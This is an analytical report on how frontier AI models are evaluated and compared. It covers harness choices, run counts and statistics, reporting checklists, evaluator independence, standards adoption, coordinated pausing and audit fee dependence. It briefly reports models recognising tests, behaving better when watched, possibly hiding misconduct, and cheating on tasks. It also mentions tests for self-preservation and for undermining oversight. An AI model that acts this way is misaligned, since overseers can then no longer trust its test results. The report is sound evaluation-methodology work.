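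The last condition is whether the model recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. If model A lies in 5% of scenarios and model B in 1%, B may be more honest or better at recognising tests. METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as mildly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misconduct, since training might have taught the model to hide it. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether a model has improved or is hiding misconduct, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

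### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for one model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Members of the public can solve all the games.

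ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer. It provides everything needed to play, and the model selects which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each developer designed for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

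| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

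The evaluator, model and games were the same throughout, so these differences don't come from a change of evaluator. A reader can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its effect ranges from about 36 to 80 points within this one model. Reasoning effort appears to matter a great deal with the Standard harness alone, but hardly at all with the adapter alone. Comparing results by cost gives a different picture again, because the adapter runs cost less at every effort level.

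Many people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely shared comparison was GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points, which is still a big improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the 92-point comparison.

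OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them.

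OpenAI gains from this recommendation, but its argument is good. A harness that discards reasoning is a greater handicap for a model trained to rely on it, so giving every model the same harness does not guarantee equal treatment. But if each developer's model runs on different software, the score partly reflects the quality of that software. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison and says it will publish both results with clear labels, which seems right. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models. The 99.9% figure is better evidence of what customers can get from the product, but ranking it against competitors would require running their models with adapters built for them.

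### How many runs a comparison needs

Even when models are tested under identical conditions, chance can still affect the results. UK AISI has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which a model has to take over in an attack of 32 steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

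Anthropic's model had twice as many successes as the other model, six to three, but the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, can check this. It assumes that the two models are equally capable and treats the total of nine successes as fixed. It then calculates how often randomly dividing the 20 runs between the models would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three.

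Mythos Preview succeeded in six of its ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of its ten. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time (p is about 0.37 in a two-sided Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually want p below 0.05. With GPT-5.5 at three successes, Mythos Preview would have needed nine to reach that threshold, since eight would have given p = 0.07.

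Ten runs are too few to show whether the models differ, since a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from 12 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 72 points in Mythos Preview's. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on European evaluation rules, that tests with too little statistical power can miss real abilities and exaggerate apparent ones.

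The usual formula for the number of runs per model is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 60% and 30%, n is about 42. Fisher's test is more conservative than the formula allows for, and the standard correction raises n to about 49. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so 42 runs would use up to 4.2 billion tokens per model instead of 1 billion. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

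Evaluators can learn more from each run by counting the steps a model completes instead of recording only pass or fail. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But not every model's average comes from the same number of runs. AISI gave those two models ten runs at the full budget, while several older models had only five.

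More runs on one network also provide little evidence about other networks. The models might rank differently on a network with other weaknesses, so once an evaluator has a moderate number of runs, it should usually use the next ones for new tasks. UK AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and Epoch AI reports 0 of 10 for every other model. On its own, the difference between 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 has a p-value of about 0.21.

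Combining many tests gives much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead than the network result does. Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen tests and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing exploits.

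The choice of checkpoint could have changed how the two companies compared. The early Mythos Preview checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same as GPT-5.5. If UK AISI had stopped testing there, readers would have seen a tie.

### Scores from different sources

Most people who compare models collect results from developers, leaderboards and academic papers rather than from a single evaluator. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words).

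At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Tests of agents, in which a model works through many steps with tools, need more settings, and the plan and limits of the test were missing in every case. Where outside evaluators and developers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. A score with a missing setting can still be correct, but readers cannot tell whether it is comparable with another score.

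Most model-benchmark pairs (98.2%) had a result from only one party. Reuel and colleagues separately examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the results differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of the disagreement is probably chance. Organisations may also be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result, which would make these groups unrepresentative. Still, rankings built from several sources are likely to contain errors large enough to swap neighbouring models.

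A shared evaluator would remove some of these differences because it would know which settings it used in each test. But if every result came from one organisation, a consistent error in its scores would be harder to find, because there would be no other scores to compare them with. Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to build tests that others can run with little extra engineering, which would let a second organisation repeat a sample of the first one's work.

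### When two developers test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic.

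Anthropic and OpenAI tested for different things in their joint safety exercise. Anthropic's tests, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), looked for flattery of users, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI's tests covered deception, resistance to jailbreaks, invented facts, and whether a model follows the instructions with the highest authority when instructions conflict. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that the scenarios were meant to reveal the most worrying things the models might attempt and did not recreate ordinary use.

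Mutual testing could in principle separate the true difference between two companies' models from the advantage that each company's tests give its own model, which a single evaluator cannot do. This advantage might arise because the company's staff know how to prompt the model, or because the company has trained it on similar problems. Let D be the true difference between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, and let h be this advantage, taken to be the same for both companies. OpenAI's tests would then show a difference of D + h, and Anthropic's would show D − h. The average of the two is D, and half the gap between them is h. If OpenAI found its model eight points ahead and Anthropic found OpenAI's model two points ahead, the true lead would be five points and the advantage from each company's own tests would be three.

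That calculation works only if both companies measure the same ability under the same conditions and have the same home advantage. The 2025 exercise did not meet these requirements, since each company chose its own tests. Asianet Newsable reported that the exercise was not meant to offer direct comparisons. The findings still support some broad statements. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models which reason before answering, such as o3 and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Because the two sets of tests agree on this, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

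A single score can also mislead. In a test for invented facts, a model that often declines to answer will invent few, but it will also be less useful. Whether it is better than a model that answers more questions but makes more mistakes depends on the use, because a mistake can do more harm in a hospital than in a trivia game.

OpenAI (2025) valued the exercise as a way to make sure that models keep facing new and challenging scenarios. A developer that has worked on its own tests for months may have trained its models to pass them, and a competitor's tests can reveal faults that its own missed. But each company is judging a rival, which gives it a reason to publish the rival's worst results. An outside evaluator that ran both companies' tests on both companies' models would keep most of the benefit and avoid that conflict of interest.

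### What to report, and when to use a threshold

For a comparison to be valid, the evaluator has to identify each model by checkpoint and date and state which safeguards were active. It should also report the harness and its settings, the token and time limits, the number of attempts, and the tools and websites the model could use. Readers also need to know whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning and roughly how long its staff spent on elicitation. Reporting standards such as STREAM cover some of these details.

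The report should also state how the evaluator scored refusals and cheating, and give the result under any other reasonable scoring rule, as METR did. It should give the number of runs and tasks each score is based on, and an uncertainty interval for the difference between the models. Separate intervals for each model are not enough, because they can overlap even when the difference is real. The evaluator should explain how it checked for leaked test material and for signs that a model recognised the test. It should also disclose if a developer could choose which results to publish.

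Few evaluators can publish all of this, since some of it is confidential, but they can still say which conditions were the same for both models without revealing what those conditions were. A comparison also stops being valid when either developer updates its model, because it depends on both models staying as they were. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when one of those assumptions no longer holds.

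Many safety decisions don't require a ranking of models. A model is too dangerous to release if it crosses a fixed threshold, and it makes little difference whether a competitor's model is slightly more or less dangerous.

It is also often easier to judge whether a model crosses a threshold than to compare two models. A comparison includes the random error of both scores, so if the errors are equal and independent, the error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of one score. A threshold test also does not require equal conditions for different models. To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluator can give the model every advantage, with safeguards off and a large budget, and see whether it still falls well short. To establish that an ability exists, a few successes may be enough. UK AISI's ten runs could not establish whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was more capable, but they showed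 that both could take over a small, undefended network unaided.

METR trusted none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it judged from other evidence that the model was below the threshold of fully automating AI research. That judgment was reasonable if the model was far below the threshold, as METR evidently believed.

Rankings remain useful for a buyer choosing between two products or a government that wants to know which developer is moving fastest. A threshold also does not help much when a model is close to it. If the limit had been a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard rule and failed under the other two. The AI Security Institute aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. For a model that cheats, this must include deciding how to score the cheating before anyone has seen the result.

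## How shared methods become standards

Evaluators that fix their scoring rules before a test, as the AI Security Institute aimed to do, can still get results that cannot be compared if their rules differ. Most evaluators choose their own methods, so a method has to spread from one organisation to others before it becomes a standard. In AI evaluation, this usually began with borrowing tasks, followed by common software, then report templates and agreed conditions for contracts. Governments have since published guidance, but the formal standards bodies have barely started.

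### Tasks and software

A test for an AI agent needs a computer with the right files and programs, instructions for the model, and a way to score what the model does. An evaluator that borrows a test may have to rebuild all of this before running it. METR published its Task Standard in 2024 to spare evaluators that work. PulseAugur's *METR releases standard for portable AI agent evaluation tasks*, an automated news summary, describes the standard as a common format for a task's instructions, environment and scoring. According to the summary, more than 1,000 tasks on subjects such as AI research and cybersecurity use the format, and UK AISI is among its adopters.

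The Task Standard specifies how to package a test but not what the test should contain, so two evaluators can both follow it and still measure different things. Following it does let each evaluator run the other's tests and check the results.

Inspect, free software that UK AISI released in 2024, covers more of the evaluation process than METR's earlier format. It sends the tasks to the model, handles errors and keeps the logs. In January 2026 METR switched its own time-horizon tests to Inspect, although nobody had ordered it to, so its best-known test now runs on another evaluator's program. Once many tasks exist for one program, an evaluator that uses a different program has to convert them. This disadvantage grows with each new user, and it would also make Inspect hard to leave if a better program came along.

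### What a report has to contain

Shared software records the settings of a test, but readers see them only if someone publishes them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for the chemical and biological benchmarks that developers cite in their system cards. Four of the eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, and the group consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

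STREAM is a checklist of just over twenty questions for each test. Many concern settings, such as the exact version of the model, the active safeguards and the number of runs. Others require the developer to explain its reasoning. It must state which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and give an example question with the model's response. If another model graded the answers, the developer must state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. It must also describe what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and state whether anyone wrote that down before the test. Two of the last questions cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them.

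Some answers could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent party, such as a national AI institute, whose statement then appears in the report. With much the same aim, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators publish enough for others to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

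STREAM is meant for developers, who get a three-page template to fill in, and for outsiders who want to grade the developers' reports. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company that ran a poor test could still do well by answering every question about it. That is a sensible limit for a first version, because a reader who knows how a test worked can often see that it was poor. Extending the checklist to other kinds of test will be harder. UK AISI lists the flexibility of report templates among the field's open questions, because evaluators run such different tests.

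### The conditions of an engagement

Evaluators have also tried to agree on the terms they work under. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist that evaluators can attach to their reports. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, groups its main requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, freedom in analysis, open methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

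SecureBio's practice illustrates the AEF-1 checklist. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. In its reports, SecureBio lists which versions it had and for how long, and says when its access was too poor to judge the risk. It chooses its own methods, writes its own conclusions and publishes corrections if it finds a mistake. METR has also used the checklist, including in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers.

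Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compared AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in science and medicine and found several gaps. One question in the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about interests over the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to that question was still "No". METR evidently told readers about the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which probably covers job talks, but an evaluator less careful than METR could complete the checklist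 without thinking of them.

Another gap matters especially for evaluators with several clients. Section 2.2 requires that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", but "the system provider" means only the company whose models are being tested. An evaluator under OpenAI's control could therefore test Anthropic's models without breaking that section, although it would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

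The AI Evaluator Forum had already asked for more than this in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories about evaluators who work inside a developer. The letter rules out evaluators that are owned or governed by any frontier AI company, whether the client or a competitor, and those that have other significant business with such companies. It also calls on each company to embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. A second version of AEF-1 could adopt the letter's wording on ownership and governance and add a period of years to the question about employment.

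### Official guidance

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, described how its member companies use outside assessors and sorted the work by purpose. An assessor may confirm what the developer did, for example by rerunning its tests. It may test the same safety claim with its own methods, which the report calls robustness. Or it may supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The difference between the first two matters because a rerun can catch a coding mistake but will repeat any flaw in the test's design.

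The Frontier Model Forum presents its report as a description of current practice. The report sets no requirements and leaves developers to decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum does concede that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare, which is notable because the Forum is an association of the companies being tested.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that CAISI belongs to, goes into more detail on method in a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which offers voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, from the choice of benchmark to the code that runs it. The draft's clearest user so far is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the governments of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and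 Kenya. The network's *Best Practice*, which UK AISI announced on 23 July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it throughout. Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025, according to DSIT (2025), the British government's technology department.

The network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing tests that a computer can grade. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find the best each model can do. By that rule, ARC Prize was free to test GPT-6 Astra with software that OpenAI had designed for the model, provided that it scored the games the same way for every model.

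The guidance also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score. It suggests setting aside 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score. This keeps tuning from inflating the score but makes the score less precise. If an evaluator reserves a quarter of a 200-question benchmark for the score, that leaves 50 questions. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the full 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a small benchmark would do well to tune on fewer questions.

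Evaluators are advised to use the five exploratory questions to check that their results broadly match published scores, because a faulty set-up can make a model perform badly. This check looks clearly too weak. A model that normally gets 80% of questions right will get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. Five questions can reveal little more than whether a model is returning gibberish.

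The network recommends established software such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, saying it reduces coding errors and makes tests easier to repeat. This is good advice, and it also shows how a tool becomes official. UK AISI wrote Inspect for its own use, other evaluators adopted it, and the network, which Britain coordinates, now recommends it to newcomers.

The guidance does not cover how to write new tests, test safeguards, measure a model's tendency to misbehave, or study whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also excludes tests of agents, although the network says that many of the practices apply to them and refers readers to NIST and METR for more. The guidance is therefore well suited to a multiple-choice biology test, but much less useful for running METR's time-horizon suite or UK AISI's simulated networks.

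It also leaves out how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step and still have no guidance on whether a score of 60% is dangerous. The institutes probably agreed most easily on the parts of the work that matter least in deciding whether to release a model. They also did not settle which steps a small evaluator should put first when money is short. UK AISI reports that the French institute suggested asking first whether the result is relevant to a decision.

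### Formal standards

A formal standard comes from a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which develops AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in a subcommittee, SC 42. NIST has described how its planned document on AI testing and evaluation could become such a standard. NIST first publishes an outline, then a "zero draft", and takes public comments on both. The draft then goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States at SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, SC 42's members negotiate the final text by consensus. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that or to have any special influence over it.

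So far this is a plan with no users. If it succeeds, the people who wrote the first draft will have to persuade a committee before they can correct an error.

Developers take part in standards committees. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* states that the company participates in SC 42 and in a NIST-led consortium. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Committees need people who know how frontier models work, and many of those people work for developers. But a company with thousands of employees can spare staff for years of meetings more easily than an evaluator with twenty, so the final standards may suit developers better than evaluators.

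### Why developers may fail to agree

Developers without a common standard may be stuck for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Developers may all want the same standard but be waiting for one another to adopt it. A score on a common test is of little use if no other developer reports one, so each keeps its own method until the others switch. The remedy is to get several developers to switch together or to make switching easy.

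Developers may instead each want their own method to become the standard. This was part of OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize over the harness, since a model does best with software that suits it. Encouraging one company to go first can make such disputes worse, because its method may become the standard for everyone. It helps to have a neutral party write the method, and to publish results by both methods, as ARC Prize did. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that third parties run every published test by one standard method. As a stopgap, it suggests that companies agree on methods among themselves, but this would require rivals to settle the same dispute.

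Each developer may instead gain from using a lenient test. Suppose that all five developers would earn more public trust if they all used a strict test, but any one of them could do better still by quietly switching to an easier one. Then, however many developers join the agreement, it will hold only if somebody can detect a switch and penalize it. Detailed reports help with detection. The same forum post describes a hypothetical company that planned ten trials, lost three to technical faults and, with the launch approaching, reported five. The company may have done this innocently, but another with the same freedom could drop the runs it disliked.

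One way to tell these situations apart is to ask what a developer would do if all its competitors adopted the standard. A developer that had only been waiting for the others would join willingly. One that preferred its own method would join reluctantly, and one that wanted leniency would say it had joined and then look for exceptions.

### How many early adopters it takes

The waiting problem is simple enough to work through. Let c be the value to a developer of using the standard when all the others use it too, and let h be the value of keeping its own method. Assume that the standard's value grows in proportion to the share of the other developers that use it. A developer then adopts the standard when

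c × (share of the others adopting) ≥ h

Take five developers, so that each has four others to watch, with c = 10 and h = 4. (The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.)

| Others already using the standard | Value of joining | Joins if h = 4 | Joins if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

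With h at 4, a developer joins once two others have. If no developer has joined, none will, and all five keep their existing methods, which are worth 4 to each, or 20 in total. If all five have joined, none wants to leave, and the total is 50. Both situations are stable, although every developer prefers the second.

The first two developers to adopt the standard have a harder time than the rule suggests. With only one other user, the standard is worth 2.5 to each of them, less than the 4 each gave up, so both would rather switch back. Once a third developer joins, each of the three has two other users and a reason to stay. The first two therefore have to hold out until then, and a public commitment or a fixed-term contract would help them do so.

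A shared evaluator makes this easier by lowering h. Part of the value of keeping one's own method is avoiding the work and disruption of changing it, which include new software, new tasks, staff training and a break with the company's earlier scores. An evaluator that already has the tasks and the harness can take over much of that work, and the developer can keep running its old tests in-house. If this brings h down to 2, a developer joins once one other has, and two users are enough for both to stay.

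The evaluator can also supply the first users. If it already tests two developers by the same method, a third can join immediately, even with h at 4. METR's joint exercise assessed four companies at the same time, so none had to go first. But h will not fall to zero, because each developer still has to give the evaluator access and engineering help, and it loses the chance to pick the method that makes its model look best.

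Real developers differ, and small differences can decide the outcome. Suppose their values of h are 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9. The first adopts the standard alone, which is enough for the second to join, and so on until all five have joined. If the second developer's value is 3 instead of 2, the first still adopts, but a standard with one user is worth only 2.5 to the others, so no one else joins. An evaluator that wants its method to spread should therefore find out which developer is nearly willing to join and make it as easy as possible for that company to change.

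The quality of the standard affects this calculation only through c, so five developers could settle on a bad test in the same way.

### Pausing together through a common auditor

A standard method could also support a more ambitious agreement, in which developers stop certain work together when any of them finds a dangerous ability in a model. Jide Alaga, who later co-wrote STREAM, and Jonas Schuett proposed this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model failed a test would pause the relevant research and development, and the other developers would pause related work when they heard of the discovery. They would all resume only after someone had analysed the ability, put precautions in place and shown that the models met agreed safety thresholds.

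Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause among AI developers. One relies on voluntary pauses and public pressure, another on an agreement among the developers, and a third on a legal duty. In the fourth, several developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.

The common auditor solves some practical problems. A developer would not have to trust a competitor's claim that it had found something alarming, because the auditor would have run the same test on everyone. The auditor could also warn others without sharing the failing model or its details. A developer whose model failed would have less reason to hide it, because its competitors would stop too. A company that pauses alone falls behind, as in the waiting problem, but here the stakes are much higher.

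Competition law is the main legal objection, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledge it. Rivals that agree to stop developing products are restricting what they offer to customers. Sending the agreement through an auditor does not make it legally safe, because the auditor may look like the hub of a "hub and spoke" arrangement. Separate contracts would not help much if each developer signed only because the others did. Advance approval from governments would be much better protection.

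False alarms are another difficulty, and they become more frequent as more developers join. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing the auditor's test by mistake and five developers test one model each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If each developer tests four models a year, the annual chance is about 64%. The auditor could require a model to fail a second, independent test before anyone paused, which would cut the annual chance to about 5%. But if each test catches 80% of dangerous models, only 64% would fail both. Test results are also often less clear than a simple pass or fail. METR trusted none of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an auditor could hardly justify an industry-wide pause with such a figure.

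A developer that has fallen behind might even welcome a failure, because it would halt the leaders. The natural solution is to limit the pause to companies whose models are close to the same ability. Which companies must pause would then depend on what counts as related work, and each company would argue that its own project was different.

The most serious objection is that developers outside the agreement would carry on while its members paused, since private contracts cannot bind companies that refuse to sign them. A short pause may do little harm while the members are well ahead, but the argument for it weakens as outsiders catch up.

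Developers could adopt part of the scheme without the pause. The auditor would tell its other clients that a dangerous ability had appeared and run the same test on their models. Each company would decide for itself what to do next. This version would lack the main protection against a race, but it would give everyone an early warning at much lower legal risk. A false alarm would lead to a few extra tests instead of a halt.

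### How early to standardise

The main argument for setting standards soon is that most published scores omit the settings readers would need to compare them. The lack of uniform rules also weakens evaluators, whom NPR described as "navigating a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. A small evaluator asking a developer for better access has a stronger position if it can point to a standard that others already follow.

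Many of the methods are new. METR (2024) described its guidelines on elicitation as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and said it had not yet done a full evaluation with them. Evaluators have learned a lot since, but models have also changed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. A formal standard from that period would probably have required this question-and-answer format shortly before models began to work for hours with tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system and then to several agents adds sources of variation.

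Once developers share a standard, each may again wait for the others to move before replacing it. Suppose all five developers use a standard worth 10 to each of them, and someone produces one that would be worth 14 to each if they all used it. Suppose also that a standard's value to a developer is proportional to how many of the other four use it. If only one developer has switched, the new standard is worth 3.5 to the next developer and the old one 7.5, so that developer keeps the old one. It switches only once two others have, when the new standard is worth 7 to it and the old one 5. A standard that is 40% better could therefore go unused for years.

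The danger is much smaller for some kinds of standard than for others. Rules for reporting and record-keeping are fairly safe to adopt now, because a full record of settings and logs stays useful when methods change. Conditions for independence can also be set early, because other professions have long experience with them, although the gaps in AEF-1 suggest that it should draw more on that experience. Standards for test methods and danger thresholds should wait, or at least carry a version number and an expiry date. The network already wants evaluators to number every version of a test, so that readers can trace a score to the exact version used.

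A standard test also gives every developer the same target. If a release or a large contract depends on one benchmark, engineers will work on whatever it measures, and the score will rise faster than the ability it is supposed to represent. This can happen without cheating, though some companies in other industries have cheated. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars' software could recognise the official test because its conditions were fixed and public, and it cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. An AI model might learn to recognise a standard safety test without any engineer intending it.

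One precaution is to standardise the procedure and keep the questions secret. NIST (2026) has launched a programme in which developers can volunteer models for tests on data the developers have not seen, in a closed environment with common measures and scoring. Keeping the data secret makes it harder to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions, so an independent reviewer would have to check them. Secret questions also become less useful over time, so someone has to decide when to retire a test, and the developers that score well on it will have a reason to keep it.

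## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

A developer that does well on an evaluator's tests has a reason to hire that evaluator again, and the evaluator has a reason to want the repeat business. Auditing has long had this problem, because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), which sets the fee rules in the international ethics code for accountants, treats any fee that a client negotiates and pays as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator with several clients can better afford to lose one of them, but that only helps if the other clients would accept an honest report.

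### How many clients are enough

Fee dependence is the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client. If all clients pay equal fees, an evaluator needs at least seven to keep each one at or below 15% of its income, since six would supply 16.7% each. A 10% limit requires ten clients.

There are probably too few frontier developers to fund an evaluator on their own if no client may supply more than 10% or 15% of its income. Under a 15% limit, five frontier clients paying equal fees could supply at most 75% of the evaluator's income, so it would need $1 million from other sources for every $3 million they paid. Under a 10% limit, it would need to find half its income elsewhere. Smaller developers, governments and foundations could provide this money. Unequal fees make the limit harder to meet, because the largest fee determines how much total income the evaluator needs. If its biggest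 client pays $4 million a year, it needs about $27 million in total to stay within 15%.

The 15% threshold in the accountants' code triggers further duties rather than setting a flat cap. If a public-interest client, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must decide whether a review by an outside accountant, before it issues its opinion, would sufficiently reduce the threat to its independence. After five such years the firm must resign unless a regulator or professional body agrees that keeping it on is in the public interest, in which case an outsider must review each year's audit. For other clients the threshold is 30% over five years, and the remedy is a review. ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, notes that the same revisions to the code made firms disclose their fees. *Audit Fee Dependency Ethics*, a set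 of study notes from the training site aCOWtancy, gives a stricter limit for listed clients, apparently the British one. Fees may not regularly exceed 10%, and the firm must warn the client's audit committee or its equivalent once it expects them to pass 5%.

IESBA gives a lack of viable alternative firms as one possible reason for an auditor to stay on after five years. An AI evaluator could nearly always give that reason, so if the field copied the code, the outside review would be the main safeguard.

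An office within a firm can also depend on a client that supplies only a small share of the firm's total income. Enron disclosed that in 2000 it paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. This was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide income of roughly $9 billion a year, so Andersen would have passed a 15% test, yet it approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron was a very big client for the Houston office that did the audit, and the partners there had far more to lose than the firm as a whole.

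The code now tells firms to check how much each partner and office depends on a single client, and suggests that a partner's pay should not depend much on one client's fees. AI evaluators should run the same check for each team. An evaluator with eight clients might have a three-person virology group that works all year for just one of them.

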